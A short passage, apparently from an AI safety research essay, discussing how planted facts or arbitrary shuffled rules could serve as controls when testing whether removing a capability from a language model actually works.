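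Planted facts can still make removal look more successful than it was. Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so the developer should plant them early and repeat them about as often as the real material. Planted facts are also a poor model of a skill such as hacking. A developer could instead plant an arbitrary skill, perhaps a shuffled rule like the one in Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, and keep a second shuffled rule out of training for comparison. But real capabilities take so little retraining to regain because they overlap with the rest of the training data, and an arbitrary rule has little of that overlap.
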